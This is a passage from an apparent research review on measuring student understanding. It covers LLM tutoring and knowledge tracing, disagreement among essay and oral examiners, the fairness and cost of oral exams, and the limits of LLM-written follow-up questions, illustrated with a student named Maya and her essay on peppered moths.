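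Mitton and colleagues kept only conversations in which the tutor was at least 75% sure of the misconception. The system therefore never had to decide whether a student had a misconception, or handle the doubtful cases in which a teacher would most want help. The study also used human tutors' judgements as the correct answers. The tutors in Pittsburgh recognised only 7% of their students' wrong ideas, so a system that agrees perfectly with tutors might repeat their mistakes. The Eedi tutors were probably more reliable because they could see a wrong answer that pointed to a particular error.

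Mitton and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which LLMs had more trouble identifying reasoning with misconceptions than correct reasoning. Human tutors have the same difficulty, though the gap may be smaller for newer LLMs.

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly tested diagnosing students' errors and responding to them separately. Some studies diagnose errors from fixed answers, while others rate a tutor's replies in conversation. Researchers have rarely tested whether a tutor that detects, diagnoses and then corrects an error does better than one that simply teaches. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Borchers and Shou, which found that LLM tutors adapted to students less well than traditional tutoring systems. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) likewise argues that LLMs alone are not enough for responsible tutoring in schools.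 These findings are about models available in 2025 or earlier.

### Estimating knowledge from a conversation

Researchers have also tried to apply knowledge tracing to transcripts. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the evidence of what a student knows is in ordinary language instead of a record of right and wrong answers. One solution is to have an LLM label the skill involved in each exchange and judge whether the student answered correctly. A tracing model can then use these labels like test answers to update its estimate of what the student knows. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2025) found that combining LLMs with knowledge tracing gave better estimates from transcripts than knowledge tracing alone.

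Conversations also vary in difficulty much more than exercises do. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) gives the example of a student whose estimated knowledge is 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The student gets a task wrong when the tutor raises the difficulty from 0.62 to 0.72. A model that ignores difficulty would lower its estimate of the student's knowledge, even though the tutor had simply asked something harder.

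In the knowledge-tracing formula, a wrong answer can lower the estimate much less when the question is hard. Suppose the estimated probability that Maya has the skill is 0.75 and she answers wrongly. With the earlier slip rate of 0.10 and guess rate of 0.20, the estimate falls to 0.27. If the question was so hard that 40% of students with the skill get it wrong and only 5% of those without it get it right, the estimate falls only to 0.56.

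Good tutoring makes it harder to judge students by the share of questions they get right, because tutors ask harder questions when a student succeeds and give more help when a student fails. A strong student and a weak one might each get about two-thirds of their answers right, the strong one on questions like the one about the leaves and the weak one on definitions after a hint. To tell them apart, a model has to account for the difficulty of each question and the help that came before it.

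Researchers usually test a knowledge-tracing model by having it predict the student's next answer. In a conversation, that answer comes moments later, on the same topic and often after the tutor has helped. A model can predict it well by learning patterns in conversations, such as students usually succeeding after a hint. The German experiments suggest a stricter test for LLM tutors. After a conversation, the LLM would predict how the student will answer each question on a test taken alone. To pass, it would have to be more accurate than someone who predicts that every answer will be right, which the tutors of the 22 seventh-graders were not.

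## Are oral examinations reliable, fair and affordable?

In the study by Herppich and colleagues, tutors misjudged many of their pupils, but no grades depended on these judgements. An examiner who questions Maya about natural selection must make the same kind of judgement within minutes and turn it into a mark. Maya could fairly ask whether another examiner would have given her the same mark, and whether her nerves or accent lowered it. Her university would also want to know how much staff time the examination took. Essays are the obvious comparison, because markers disagree about those too.

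### How much essay markers disagree

In 1912, the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of the same two English papers to 200 teachers. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that the marks for a single paper could differ by as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100. The student's own teacher had passed one of the papers, but 22 of the other teachers failed it.

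Meadows and Billington write that Starch and Elliott expected mathematics teachers to agree more closely. But when they sent out a geometry paper in 1913, teachers gave it marks from 28 to 95, according to ASCD's *The Case Against Percentage Grades*. Some teachers took off points only for wrong answers, others gave partial credit, and some counted neatness and spelling.

Ranges like these depend on the most extreme markers and so exaggerate the usual disagreement. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) also reports the probable error of the marks, which is the distance from the middle mark within which half the teachers fall. It was 4.0 and 4.8 points for the two English papers and 7.5 for the geometry paper. A difference of 7.5 points is still enough to move many students across a pass mark.

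Markers can still rank papers in much the same order. In a 1930 study that Brookhart and colleagues include, 25 algebra teachers marked the same 25 papers, and the typical teacher's marks correlated at 0.946 with the average marks. The figure for English teachers was 0.917. But markers aren't always consistent with themselves. In another study, 30 English teachers marked five compositions twice, two months apart, and a fifth of the compositions changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

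Brimi tested whether training would help. English teachers in one American school district spent two days learning a scheme that judges writing on traits such as ideas, organisation and word choice. They then all marked the same student essay, and the 73 who used a 100-point scale gave it scores from 50 to 96. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi accepted that teachers' own views might have affected their marks. The teachers had also decided for themselves how many points each trait was worth, so they were not all using the same rubric.

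National examinations control marking more tightly. *Marking consistency metrics*, published in 2018 by Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, estimated the probability that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one a senior examiner's marking would give. It was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Ofqual called this a stringent test because more than one mark can be legitimate for the same answer. Sherwood, a critic of the system, points out that Ofqual has published these figures by subject only once.

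### Strict and lenient examiners

Two markers of an essay read the same words, but two examiners who question a student separately hear different answers, partly because they ask different questions. Oral examiners can therefore affect a student's mark both by what they draw out and by how strictly they judge it.

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* (McManus and colleagues, 2006), the largest study of examiner strictness, isolated the effect of judging in the clinical examination that doctors take to join the Royal Colleges of Physicians in the United Kingdom. Examiners watch candidates examine patients, take a medical history and handle a difficult conversation. They judge a live performance, as they would in an oral examination, although this one isn't purely oral.

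The colleges had worried about examiners' strictness for decades. In an earlier version of the examination, 46% of the 367 candidates seen by one examiner passed, compared with 66% of other candidates. He examined them alongside ten different colleagues, so his influence probably explains much of the gap.

In the newer version, two examiners watch each task together and mark it without conferring. Because both see the same patient and hear the same words, any difference between their marks comes from the examiners. If A examines with B, and B later examines with C, researchers can also compare A with C. McManus and colleagues linked 1,259 examiners in this way, using 142,030 marks that they had given to 10,145 candidates. Their statistical model treats each mark as the result of a contest:

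log-odds of a mark = candidate's ability − difficulty of the task − difficulty of earning that mark − strictness of the examiner

Candidates' ability varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.87 on this scale, compared with 0.33 for examiners' strictness and 0.10 for task difficulty. Squaring these figures gives the variances, so candidates accounted for about 87% of the systematic variation, examiners for 12% and tasks for 1%.

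Under this model, 0.33 means that examiner strictness has a modest effect on a single task. A candidate with an even chance of passing with an average examiner would have roughly a 40% chance with an examiner one standard deviation stricter, and a 60% chance with one a standard deviation more lenient. But each candidate sees ten examiners, whose differences partly cancel out. When McManus and colleagues adjusted the marks for strictness, 2.6% of candidates went from fail to pass, 1.5% went from pass to fail, and the other 96% kept the same result.

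Most universities can't provide ten examiners for each student. With only one, strict and lenient marking don't average out, so if Maya got a strict examiner, her mark would reflect the full effect. The study also left out disagreements about particular candidates, such as when an examiner who is lenient on average dislikes someone. Both examiners watched the same encounter, so the study couldn't measure how an examiner's own questions affect what a candidate says.

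Even with ten examiners, a candidate's score is quite uncertain. A candidate who scored the pass mark, 41 on a scale from 14 to 56, could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 35 to 47. Much of this uncertainty probably comes from which topics a candidate happens to get, since a doctor who has worked in cardiology will do better with a heart patient. McManus and colleagues thought such differences explained why their model fitted many middling candidates poorly.

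Differences in strictness between examiners were a worse problem in an ordinary university course. *Use of Oral Exams* (Brown and Jayakumar, 2026) describes a programming course for 53 materials engineering students at Ohio State University. Students had a week to solve three programming problems at home and could use AI tools. The examiner then chose one problem at random, and the student spent about eight minutes explaining their solution and modifying the code on the spot. The instructor examined some students and two teaching assistants examined the rest. All three used the same rubric, but the instructor's marks were much lower, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

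Brown and Jayakumar raised the marks of the instructor's students until their average matched that of the assistants' students. This is reasonable when students are assigned to examiners at random, because the two groups should be about equally able. The adjustment corrects for an examiner's general strictness but not for a misjudgement of one student. It also doesn't show whether the instructor was too harsh or the assistants too lenient.

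They blamed the rubric, which gave full marks for a "deep/robust understanding" without describing what that looks like. For the next examination, they asked instead for an explanation that was correct, complete but concise, and in simple terms. They also plan to have the assistants practise marking example answers.

### Fixed questions or free follow-ups

Traditional oral examinations, in which examiners ask whatever they like, have a poor record. Most American medical boards dropped them around 1970 because of evidence that they added little to the other tests. In a structured oral, examiners ask set questions and mark the answers against set criteria.

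Reviewers searching the literature up to the end of 2022 found 24 studies of structured orals in medicine and other health courses. In one study, Cronbach's alpha was 0.80 for the structured version and 0.50 for the traditional one. In another, reliability was 0.7 to 0.8 when candidates were rated in a structured way and 0.3 to 0.4 when they were not. Marks from structured orals also had a correlation of 0.44 with marks on a written theory paper, compared with 0.20 for traditional orals, which could have been due to chance.

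A standard formula gives a sense of how much structure is worth. If a test has reliability r, a test n times as long has a reliability of

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

An unstructured oral exam with a reliability of 0.35 would have to be between five and six times as long to reach 0.75. If its inconsistency came mainly from the examiner, the extra time would also have to be with new examiners.

The reviewers recommended converting all traditional orals to structured ones, but they didn't pool the reliability figures. They also left out semi-structured orals, where examiners have set questions but can depart from them. Their results therefore favour the kind of oral with the least room for follow-up questions. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) still lists reliability, bias and standardisation as problems for oral examinations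 in medicine.

A fully standardised oral exam, in which the examiner reads the same questions to everyone and says nothing else, is effectively a written test with spoken answers. Two examiners would probably agree on Maya's mark, but neither could ask her what she meant by "because there is no variation".

Interactive orals are unscripted conversations built around a realistic situation, such as a mock job interview or a nurse handing over patients. Droulers, Krautloher and Shaeri (2025), in *Interactive oral assessment*, describe a version in which each question follows from what the student has just said. They see it as an advantage that no two students have the same conversation, because this makes cheating harder. But it also makes marks harder to compare. Brownlie (2026), in *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating*, reports on Norwegian school examinations in which the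 discussion after a student's presentation lasted from 7 to 23 minutes. With the same examiners, some students answered fewer than ten questions and others nearly fifty.

It can be fair to ask some students more questions than others. The Ohio State assistants were told to move on once they could place a student on the rubric, so a clear answer ended the questioning early and a vague one prolonged it. A rule like this gives examiners similar amounts of evidence about each student, rather than equal time with each. It's fair only if examiners stop for that reason, and not because they are bored or have prejudged the student.

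In *The Conversational Exam*, Barba and Stegner (2026) describe writing follow-up questions in advance. They teach engineering computation at George Washington University, and their students write short programs in front of the examiners while explaining what they are doing. For each of 60 questions, a sheet gives the expected answer, a hint for students who struggle, a simpler question for those who still can't start, and a harder one for those who finish quickly. One harder question is how an answer would change if a matrix weren't symmetric. The harder question can raise a student's mark for conceptual understanding from "proficient" to "excellent", and the simpler one lowers it to "developing".

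Maya's teacher could do the same with the moths. She would ask every student the question about identical pale moths. She would then ask those who answered it about moths that ate different leaves as caterpillars, and give those who got stuck a prompt about what the surviving moths pass on to their young. She would hear far more of Maya's reasoning than from a single question, and a colleague could use the same sheet to examine the next student in the same way.

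An examiner who follows a branching script would lose the chance to pursue an unexpected answer, as Erlwanger pursued Benny's. To allow for this, examiners could ask one unscripted question whenever an answer fits none of the branches, and record the question so that a second marker can take it into account.

Even with a script, a short oral exam can cover only a few questions. In the conversational exam, students drew their two questions out of paper bags, and a few who answered badly complained that this was unfair. Barba and Stegner thought the unfamiliar format was partly to blame, but the students had a point, because a student who knows most of the course can still draw a question on the topic she skipped.

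### The same questions, spoken and written

Huxham, Campbell and Westwood (2010), in *Oral versus written assessments*, ran one of the few direct comparisons of oral and written tests. They randomly assigned 99 first-year biology students at Edinburgh Napier University to answer the same seven questions on evolution and ecology either aloud or on paper. One question was why most wild plants have an even number of chromosomes. The students had already seen the questions in a revision list. The oral test lasted up to 15 minutes and the written test 30, because writing is slower. Interviewers could repeat or rephrase a question but not interpret it.

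The 45 students who took the oral averaged 8.17 out of 14, and the 46 who took the written version averaged 6.24. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a change of format alone. In a separate test, 24 third-year students answered spoken and written questions about their field report and the skills they had used in the fieldwork. They averaged 5.4 out of 6 on the spoken questions and 4.6 on the written ones.

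Students may have shown more of what they knew in the oral. Huxham and colleagues cite a study of 25 schoolchildren who did much better on two science questions in an interview than children of their age usually did in writing. The children often understood the science but had misread the questions. Rephrasing the questions could have helped the Edinburgh students in the same way.

The marking is another possible explanation. The interviewers marked the spoken answers straight after each conversation, while two markers who didn't know the students' names marked the written ones. Huxham and colleagues mention Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to count by tapping its hoof but was responding to its owner's unconscious signals. A friendly interviewer's nod could cue a student in the same way. In the third-year test, students who gave incomplete spoken answers also got a further question, which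 the written test couldn't offer.

Higher marks alone don't show that the oral exam measured understanding better, just as a rise in everyone's score doesn't show that follow-up questions did. Huxham and colleagues had no later test to check either format against.

More recent reports are weaker evidence because they compare different years of students. At the University of South Australia, interactive orals replaced supervised written finals in two laboratory science degrees. The Educator's *Verbal assessments a 'valuable alternative' to traditional exams* reports that final assessment scores improved by 15% and student satisfaction rose by 40%. *Rethinking Assessment* (2026), a two-year study of business students at an Icelandic university, also found higher average grades after the university introduced oral finals. The higher marks could reflect better preparation or more generous examiners.

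### Nerves, language and disability

Nerves are the most familiar factor unrelated to the subject that can lower a mark in an oral examination. Brownlie cites a German study that found university students were more anxious in oral examinations than in written ones. The Edinburgh students who took the oral also tended to report more nervousness, but the difference could have been due to chance.

One third-year student there wrote about trying so hard to sound professional that they avoided the word "niche", despite being 95% sure it was right. An examiner would have heard a vaguer answer and might have concluded that the student didn't know the term. Huxham and colleagues suggest that anxiety may also explain the better marks, because nervous students prepare more. Anxiety might therefore raise the class average while greatly lowering a few students' marks on the day.

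Some of the fear comes from unfamiliarity, so practice should reduce it. At Ohio State, students answered a short spoken question at the end of every lab session. For instance, after calculating that inflating a balloon takes 7 joules of work, they had to explain why an answer 100 times larger would be unreasonable. The staff also acted out a mock examination in front of the class. Bruff's *Implementing Oral Exams for Learning and Assessment* describes a course on Tibetan history in which students often found the oral less frightening than they had expected.

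Students working in a second language may understand the subject but need longer to find the words, and an examiner can mistake the delay for doubt. In *Is this Really your Work?*, Cong-Lem (2025) collected written reflections from 24 master's students of English linguistics in Vietnam, whose teacher had interviewed them about their own coursework. Even at this level, some worried about forgetting things under pressure or having to speak quickly. Cong-Lem thinks the pressure was more social than linguistic, although having to speak quickly in a foreign language is partly a language problem.

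The evidence on second-language students is mixed. Droulers and colleagues cite research in which international students in Australia struggled with written assessments and preferred talking face to face. In Edinburgh, however, two non-native English speakers asked to move from the oral to the written test. Universities could let students choose the format where the learning goals allow it, or give slower speakers more time, as they already do for some students in written examinations.

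Either oral or written examinations can be harder for a student, depending on the disability. In a British survey of 229 students with disabilities, written examinations were the least popular kind of assessment and oral examinations were among the most popular. Students with dyslexia were especially likely to favour oral examinations, and one of the Edinburgh students asked to move into the oral group because of dyslexia. A student who stammers would have good reason to prefer a written examination.

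Oral examinations also lose the anonymity of essay marking. Huxham and colleagues quote a handbook for new lecturers that tells them to "beware of and avoid orals" because of possible bias. They found no sign that any group did worse in their own orals, but they had too few students to detect anything except a very large bias. An examiner might unconsciously mark a student down for her accent, and a rubric can reduce this bias but not eliminate it.

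A university could check for this kind of bias by recording its orals and having a second marker grade some of the transcripts without names or voices. If students with a particular accent did consistently worse with the live examiner than with the second marker, that would be evidence of bias. Transcripts leave out hesitation and tone, so a small gap could have other causes.

In the journal *Educational Researcher*, Andrea Fenton argued that oral examinations build relationships between students and teachers, prepare students for work and motivate them to learn more deeply, according to Bruff's summary. Fenton accepts that they take time, cause anxiety and allow biased marking, and suggests design choices to limit each problem. *Oral Assessment in the AI Era*, a reply in the same journal in March 2026, discussed her argument under the headings of equity, validity and scale.

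Students mostly view oral exams favourably. Across 12 of the health studies in the review of structured orals, about 80% of students accepted the format. In Edinburgh, 13 of the students who gave their views preferred the oral, and four preferred a written test. One said that having to speak exposes people who have memorised a paragraph "like a parrot". The Icelandic students valued the chance to clarify what they meant, but they worried about performing under pressure and about consistent marking. A student may reasonably think an oral is fairer because she can explain herself, but also less fair because her friend had a more lenient examiner.

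### What oral examinations cost

Examiner time depends on how long each student talks and how many staff are in the room. The figures below leave out preparation, breaks and any marking afterwards.

| Examination | Time per student | Examiner minutes per student |
|---|---|---|
| UK physicians' clinical examination | 100 minutes, two examiners throughout | 200 |
| Edinburgh first-year biology oral | Up to 15 minutes, one interviewer | Up to 15 |
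| Ohio State programming oral | About 8 minutes, one examiner | About 8 |
| Conversational exam | About 5 minutes, three staff | About 15 |

Examining a class of 100 for 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. If staff settle the marks during the conversation, they save the time they would have spent marking scripts. A historian in Bruff's collection spent less time giving and grading orals than she would have spent on written examinations. But marks settled during the conversation may be too generous to prompted answers, as they were with Challen and Zilles's AI examiner, and having a second marker check recordings would take up much of the time saved.

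Barba and Stegner examined 58 students in ten half-hour sessions over two days. Five or six students sat around a table with their laptops and took turns answering while the others watched. The lead instructor asked the questions, a second instructor filled in the marking sheets and a teaching assistant kept time. Students could ask an AI system to explain an error message but not to write code, and the second instructor checked this by watching their shared screens.

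Examining students in groups cut the lead instructor's time to about five minutes per student, but three people each spent five hours, and that total of 15 hours is about twice what one examiner at Ohio State would need for a class of that size. Barba and Stegner put considerable effort into preparing the question sheets, though they can reuse them. The group format also weakens the measurement, because students who answer later have had more time to settle and may learn something from the earlier answers.

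Larger classes need more examiners, who may not be equally strict. *Scaling Interactive Oral Assessments for Large Class Sizes in Computer Science* (2026), from Dublin City University, warns that using several examiners risks inconsistent marks and recommends training the assistants and giving them easy-to-follow rubrics. One American course on diversity and race relied on teaching assistants to examine 279 students in one year and 167 in another.

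Examining only some students is cheaper still. The University of Waterloo's *Implementing Oral Assessments* suggests choosing them at random or picking out assignments that need further discussion. Choosing some at random keeps students from assuming the teacher suspects them of cheating. But a sample can't provide a mark for everyone, so it is better for checking how well a class understands its submitted work than for grading.

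Universities have adopted oral assessment despite these costs. Brownlie wrote in August 2026 that universities and some schools in New South Wales were increasingly using it against AI cheating. According to Times Higher Education, more than 30 universities in Australasia, Europe and South-East Asia have used interactive orals since 2015. The Australian National University's *Interactive Orals* mentions classes of up to 130 students. The University of Sydney has used orals in place of some written business assignments for two years.

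Brownlie recommends using orals to supplement written work. In her example, a history student hands in an annotated draft and then spends five minutes explaining a source she chose, a revision she made and how AI shaped her thinking. Five minutes with one examiner is a weak basis for a whole grade, but it can reasonably count for part of one. If the conversation made up a fifth of Maya's grade, an examiner who marked ten points too strictly would lower her grade by two points.

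## Can software write follow-up questions that measure understanding?

A short oral examination is quick to give only if the questions are ready beforehand. Barba and Stegner wrote a hint, a simpler question and a harder one for each of their 60 questions, and could reuse them with every student. No teacher has time to prepare that much material for each of 100 different essays. An LLM can read Maya's essay and write a question about it in seconds, and the question will usually sound like one a good examiner would ask.

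A question that counts towards a mark must do more than sound right. The table lists the requirements, each with a question for Maya that fails it.

| Requirement | A question that fails it |
|---|---|
| It bears on the idea the teacher wants to know about | "Why did you describe the soot before the birds?" This is about how Maya organised her essay. |
| Students who understand can answer it, and others can't | "What colour did the moths become?" Anyone who has read the essay can answer. |
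| It leaves the answer to the student | "Wouldn't identical moths stay pale, since they have no differences to pass on?" Maya only has to agree. |
| Somebody knows how difficult it is | A new question about moth genetics that no student has ever answered. If Maya gets it wrong, she may be weak or the question may be very hard. |
| The mark means the same as other students' marks | An easy question for Maya and a hard one for her classmate, with one mark for each correct answer |

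A teacher can often tell by reading a question that it is off the point or gives the answer away, but she needs students' answers to tell how difficult it is or how sharply it separates students who understand from those who don't. A question written for Maya alone is answered only by Maya.

### From templates to LLMs

Early software had few of these problems because it could ask only a narrow range of questions. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) gives "a + b = ?" as a simple example of a template that software fills with numbers. The tools that question students about their own programs also fill in templates, so the designer knows in advance which idea each question targets. But one template can produce questions of very different difficulty, as Caniço and Santos found when they asked about loops.

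Hand-built conversations allow more. For the ETS volcano task, experts first analysed the subject, then diagrammed the paths a conversation could take and linked each of the characters' lines to a skill. A language specialist wrote patterns to recognise students' answers and revised them after seeing what people typed. Scoring was simple because the designers knew what each path meant, but building the task was slow and expensive.

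In a 2024 study, *Complex Conversations*, ETS researchers built an LLM version of the volcano conversation. They revised their instructions to the LLM more than 50 times, partly to stop it from giving away answers. They then compared ten conversations from this version with ten from the hand-built one. Middle-school students had taken the hand-built version years earlier, while the LLM version was tested with simulated students given roles such as a middle-school student or a scientist.

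The LLM used more academic words and more complicated sentences. This would be a drawback in a real assessment, because a student might understand volcanoes but not the question. The comparison can't show how often that would happen, since it covered only the software's side of the conversation. Some of the difference may come from the LLM adjusting its language to a pretend scientist.

The sample exchanges show more about whether the questions measure understanding than the language scores do. In the hand-built version, a student agreed with Art, a computer character who plays a fellow student. When asked "Why?", the student replied that Art was a computer and knew everything, which revealed that the student had no scientific reason for agreeing.

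In the LLM version, the student said that scientists watch for changes in the seismometer (an instrument that records earthquakes). The LLM said this was correct, explained that the changes that matter are more frequent and more intense earthquakes, and moved on to another topic, though the student had mentioned neither change. When someone asked for a hint, the LLM compared an eruption to a drumroll that gets faster as the big moment approaches, and asked what this might suggest about earthquakes. A student who knows nothing about volcanoes could answer from the analogy alone.

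### Answers that nobody planned for

Software also has to choose its next question when a student says something strange. In *Identifying and Addressing Unexpected Responses in Conversation-Based Assessments*, Zapata-Rivera, Lehman and colleagues (2018) collected 72 such cases, such as "Make it stop please," from 59 students who had used five hand-built ETS tasks. They sorted the cases into 11 categories, including confusion, frustration, lack of motivation, requests for help and obscenities meant to test the system.

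Uninformative answers matter for validity because software can easily record them as ignorance. A student who types "idk" may not know the answer, or may be bored. A student who repeats an earlier answer may have nothing to add, or may think the software didn't understand the first time. Zapata-Rivera and colleagues treat the resulting differences in scores as construct-irrelevant variance.

Three experienced teachers then reviewed the cases, two to each case. They considered the researchers' proposed replies appropriate 85% of the time, but had trouble agreeing on what was wrong with the student. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.45 for frustration, 0.31 for lack of motivation and lower for the other categories. It would be unwise to trust software to decide whether a student is confused or bored if two teachers reading the transcript can't agree.

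A neutral reply lets the software continue without deciding what an answer means. The hand-built system used to ask "How is this related to our conversation?" whenever it couldn't classify an answer, even if part of the answer was relevant. The researchers changed this to "Please tell me more." The teachers also warned against letting a character step in before students had a chance to show what they understood. An LLM will recognise far more answers than the old patterns did, so these breakdowns should be rarer, but the LLM still needs a rule for what to ask when an answer has several possible explanations.

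### Questions drafted from a marked essay

*Beyond Static Scoring* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) describes a system that asks students about the weakest evidence in their essays. The paper's example is an essay about democracy in ancient Athens. An LLM writes a rubric from the course materials, marks the essay from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and gives its reasons. It then drafts up to three follow-up questions. Some ask for an example or a source where the mark was doubtful. Others ask the student to rephrase an idea or apply it in another context, to check that the work is the student's own. An instructor can edit the output at every stage.

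After the student answers, the LLM marks everything again. In an illustrative example, the mark for using evidence rises from 3 to 4 because the student explains more precisely how two sources support the argument.

When there is room for only a few questions, it makes sense to ask about the marks that are still in doubt. If Maya's essay clearly earns full marks for describing the moths but doesn't show whether she knows why variation must be inherited, her teacher will learn more from a question about inheritance than from another one about soot.

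The paper's abstract claims much more than this, describing the follow-up stage as essential for validity and effective at diagnosing superficial reasoning. But no students used the system. Nine university instructors tried it with assignments from their own courses, wrote the "student" essays and answers themselves, and then filled in a survey.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the nine instructors gave the automatic marks an average of 3.7 for reflecting a student's actual understanding, and gave the follow-up questions and second marking 3.9 for helping to reveal it. Two instructors each choosing one point higher would produce about that gap. The instructors had also written the answers themselves, so they already knew the quality of what they were judging.

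To test the claim, researchers would need to check whether the second marks matched real students' results on an independent test better than the first marks did. Otherwise, a higher second mark is hard to interpret because it may only reflect generous marking of prompted answers, as it did with Challen and Zilles's live examiner.

One instructor recommended matching the difficulty of the questions to each student's level. That would keep weak students from getting stuck and strong ones from coasting, but it would make the marks harder to compare.

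### A simulated viva that tests authorship

The viva simulator in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) instead instructs Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google LLM, to act as an examiner and find out whether the student wrote the submitted work. The model asks four or five questions, each based on the essay or on the last answer. It then writes a paragraph of assessment and gives a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the student wrote the essay. A human examiner reads the transcript and makes the final judgement.

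The demonstration used a theology essay that Drake wrote as an Oxford undergraduate in 2012. In it, he argued that Jesus opposed the prosbul, a legal device for avoiding the forgiveness of debts. Drake answered the questions himself, and the simulator identified him as the author with 95% confidence.

All five questions were about the essay's argument. One asked how Drake would counter scholars who read the debts in the Lord's Prayer as a symbol for sins. Such questions test whether someone can defend the thesis, and an expert who had never seen the essay might have answered them just as well. The simulator even gave Drake credit for a parallel he had not drawn in the essay. That is good evidence that he knows the subject, but little evidence of who wrote the essay.

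The questions also summarised the essay. The first told Drake which verses he had discussed and what he had concluded from them, so someone who had submitted the essay unread would have learned its main claim from the examiner. A question like "How did you deal with Matthew 6?" would have required him to state the claim himself.

The demonstration involved one person, who had written the essay. To know how to interpret a score of 95, Church and colleagues would have to test the simulator on people who did not write the essays they submitted, including some who had studied them carefully. They acknowledge that the simulator praised the student too often and that making every student's examination equally hard would be difficult.

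### Steering a conversation towards evidence

An LLM with no plan can talk about moths for half an hour without reaching inherited variation. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM draws out more evidence of a skill when it knows what the assessor is looking for. The system, Google's Vantage, measures how well people collaborate. A person works with AI teammates on a science or debate task for about 30 minutes, by typing or speaking.

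In the steered version, a single LLM writes the lines for all the teammates and has access to the marking rubric. To assess how someone resolves conflict, the LLM can have one teammate start a disagreement and keep it going until the person has shown how they handle it. In the unsteered version, separate LLMs play the teammates without that plan.

The researchers recruited 188 people aged 18 to 25, who produced 373 usable conversations. A conversation counted as containing evidence about a skill if a marker could score the skill from it. Evidence about the targeted skill appeared in 92.4% of the conversations that the LLM steered towards project management and 85% of those it steered towards conflict resolution. Both figures were significantly higher than for unsteered conversations. Steering towards conflict resolution produced more evidence about that skill than steering towards project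 management did, so the LLM wasn't simply making people talk more.

Some participants first read an instruction to pay particular attention to their role in one of the skills, but it made no detectable difference. If the same holds for knowledge, a university can't expect much from telling students to "show your understanding" and would do better to ask questions that require it.

The percentages measure how often a marker could award a score, not how often the score was right. The two human experts agreed only moderately on the conversations (kappa between 0.45 and 0.64), and the LLM marker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

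Vantage's task was also easier than examining a student in biology. An LLM playing a teammate can start an argument without revealing how to settle it, so it can steer the conversation strongly without supplying the skill being tested. But an LLM that steers Maya towards inheritance by mentioning genes has already given her part of the explanation. Steering caused the same problem in Challen and Zilles's system.

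### Comparing students who answered different questions

Globerson and colleagues liken their steering to a computerised adaptive test, which gives harder questions to people who are doing well and easier ones to people who are struggling. Test makers have used such tests for decades, and their method of comparing scores is the best available template for follow-up questions. The method relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that place students and questions on the same scale. McManus and colleagues used a closely related model to compare strict and lenient examiners.

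Isley and colleagues use a common version:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

The number b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The average student has an ability of 0, and about 95% of students have abilities between −2 and 2. The number a is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

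The strength of an answer as evidence depends on the question's discrimination, a. If a question has a difficulty of 0 and a is 1.3, a student with an ability of 1 has a 79% chance of answering correctly and a student with an ability of −1 has a 21% chance, so the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is about 3.7. If a is 0.3, the chances are 57% and 43%, and the ratio is about 1.3.

Difficulty makes it possible to compare students who answered different questions. If Maya and a classmate each get two out of three questions right, a simple count gives them the same mark. When all the questions have a discrimination of 1, a student is most likely to get two out of three if her ability is about 0.7 above their difficulty. Maya's estimated ability is therefore 1.7 if her questions had a difficulty of 1, while her classmate's is −0.3 if his had a difficulty of −1.

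The calculation works only if b, the question's difficulty, is already known. Test makers estimate it by giving each question to many students. When an LLM has just written a question for Maya, her answer is the only data, and one answer isn't enough to estimate both her ability and the question's difficulty. The calculation also usually assumes that answers are independent once ability is known. Several follow-ups on the same point break that assumption, because a student who has misunderstood the point will tend to get them all wrong.

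The language-learning company Duolingo dealt with the missing difficulty by having software choose from prewritten follow-up questions. According to Duolingo's *Test Update*, its English test added an adaptive speaking task in July 2025. An animated character asks six to eight questions, and the test taker has 35 seconds to answer each. Duolingo used LLMs to help write the questions and a rubric for each one, and experts reviewed them all before use. After every answer, software judges how completely the person answered. It may then ask about an idea the person hasn't covered, or choose a more demanding question.

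Duolingo's researchers described the scoring in a paper in *Language Testing*. They found that accounting for each question's difficulty made scores more consistent when people retook the test. Duolingo reports that the improvement was equivalent to making the test about 31% longer. By the standard formula relating test length to reliability, that would raise a reliability of 0.80 to about 0.84.

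That gain came from a better way of scoring the conversations, so it doesn't show that follow-up questions measure speaking better than fixed ones. Duolingo does have some evidence that they do. Scores on its new task correlated slightly more strongly than scores on its older one-way tasks with scores from IELTS, an English test with a human interviewer. But the company was assessing its own product, and the scores may correlate partly because both conversations reward people who are at ease in conversation. That ease is arguably part of what a speaking test should measure, though.

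A follow-up question that explains how moths inherit their colour could give away the answer in a biology test, but it does no harm in a speaking test, where the topic is only something to talk about and the examiner is assessing grammar and fluency.

Maya's university could still copy the method. Teachers could build a bank of questions on natural selection, such as those about identical moths, leaves and bacteria, and try them out on one year's students. The next year, an LLM could read each essay and pick the questions that relate to its gaps. The bank wouldn't include questions about a sentence that only Maya wrote, so the examiner could ask every student two questions from the bank, which would make the marks comparable, and one written for their essay.

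### Trying generated questions on real students

One of the largest field studies of LLM-written questions took place in American colleges in spring 2025. Isley and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write a ten-question, multiple-choice exam for each course from its syllabus and past assignments. One prompt generated a question and another classified it as good or bad. Both good and bad questions were then added to the instructions as examples for the next attempt. Once 20 questions had been approved, the LLM checked the answers and kept the ten it rated hardest.

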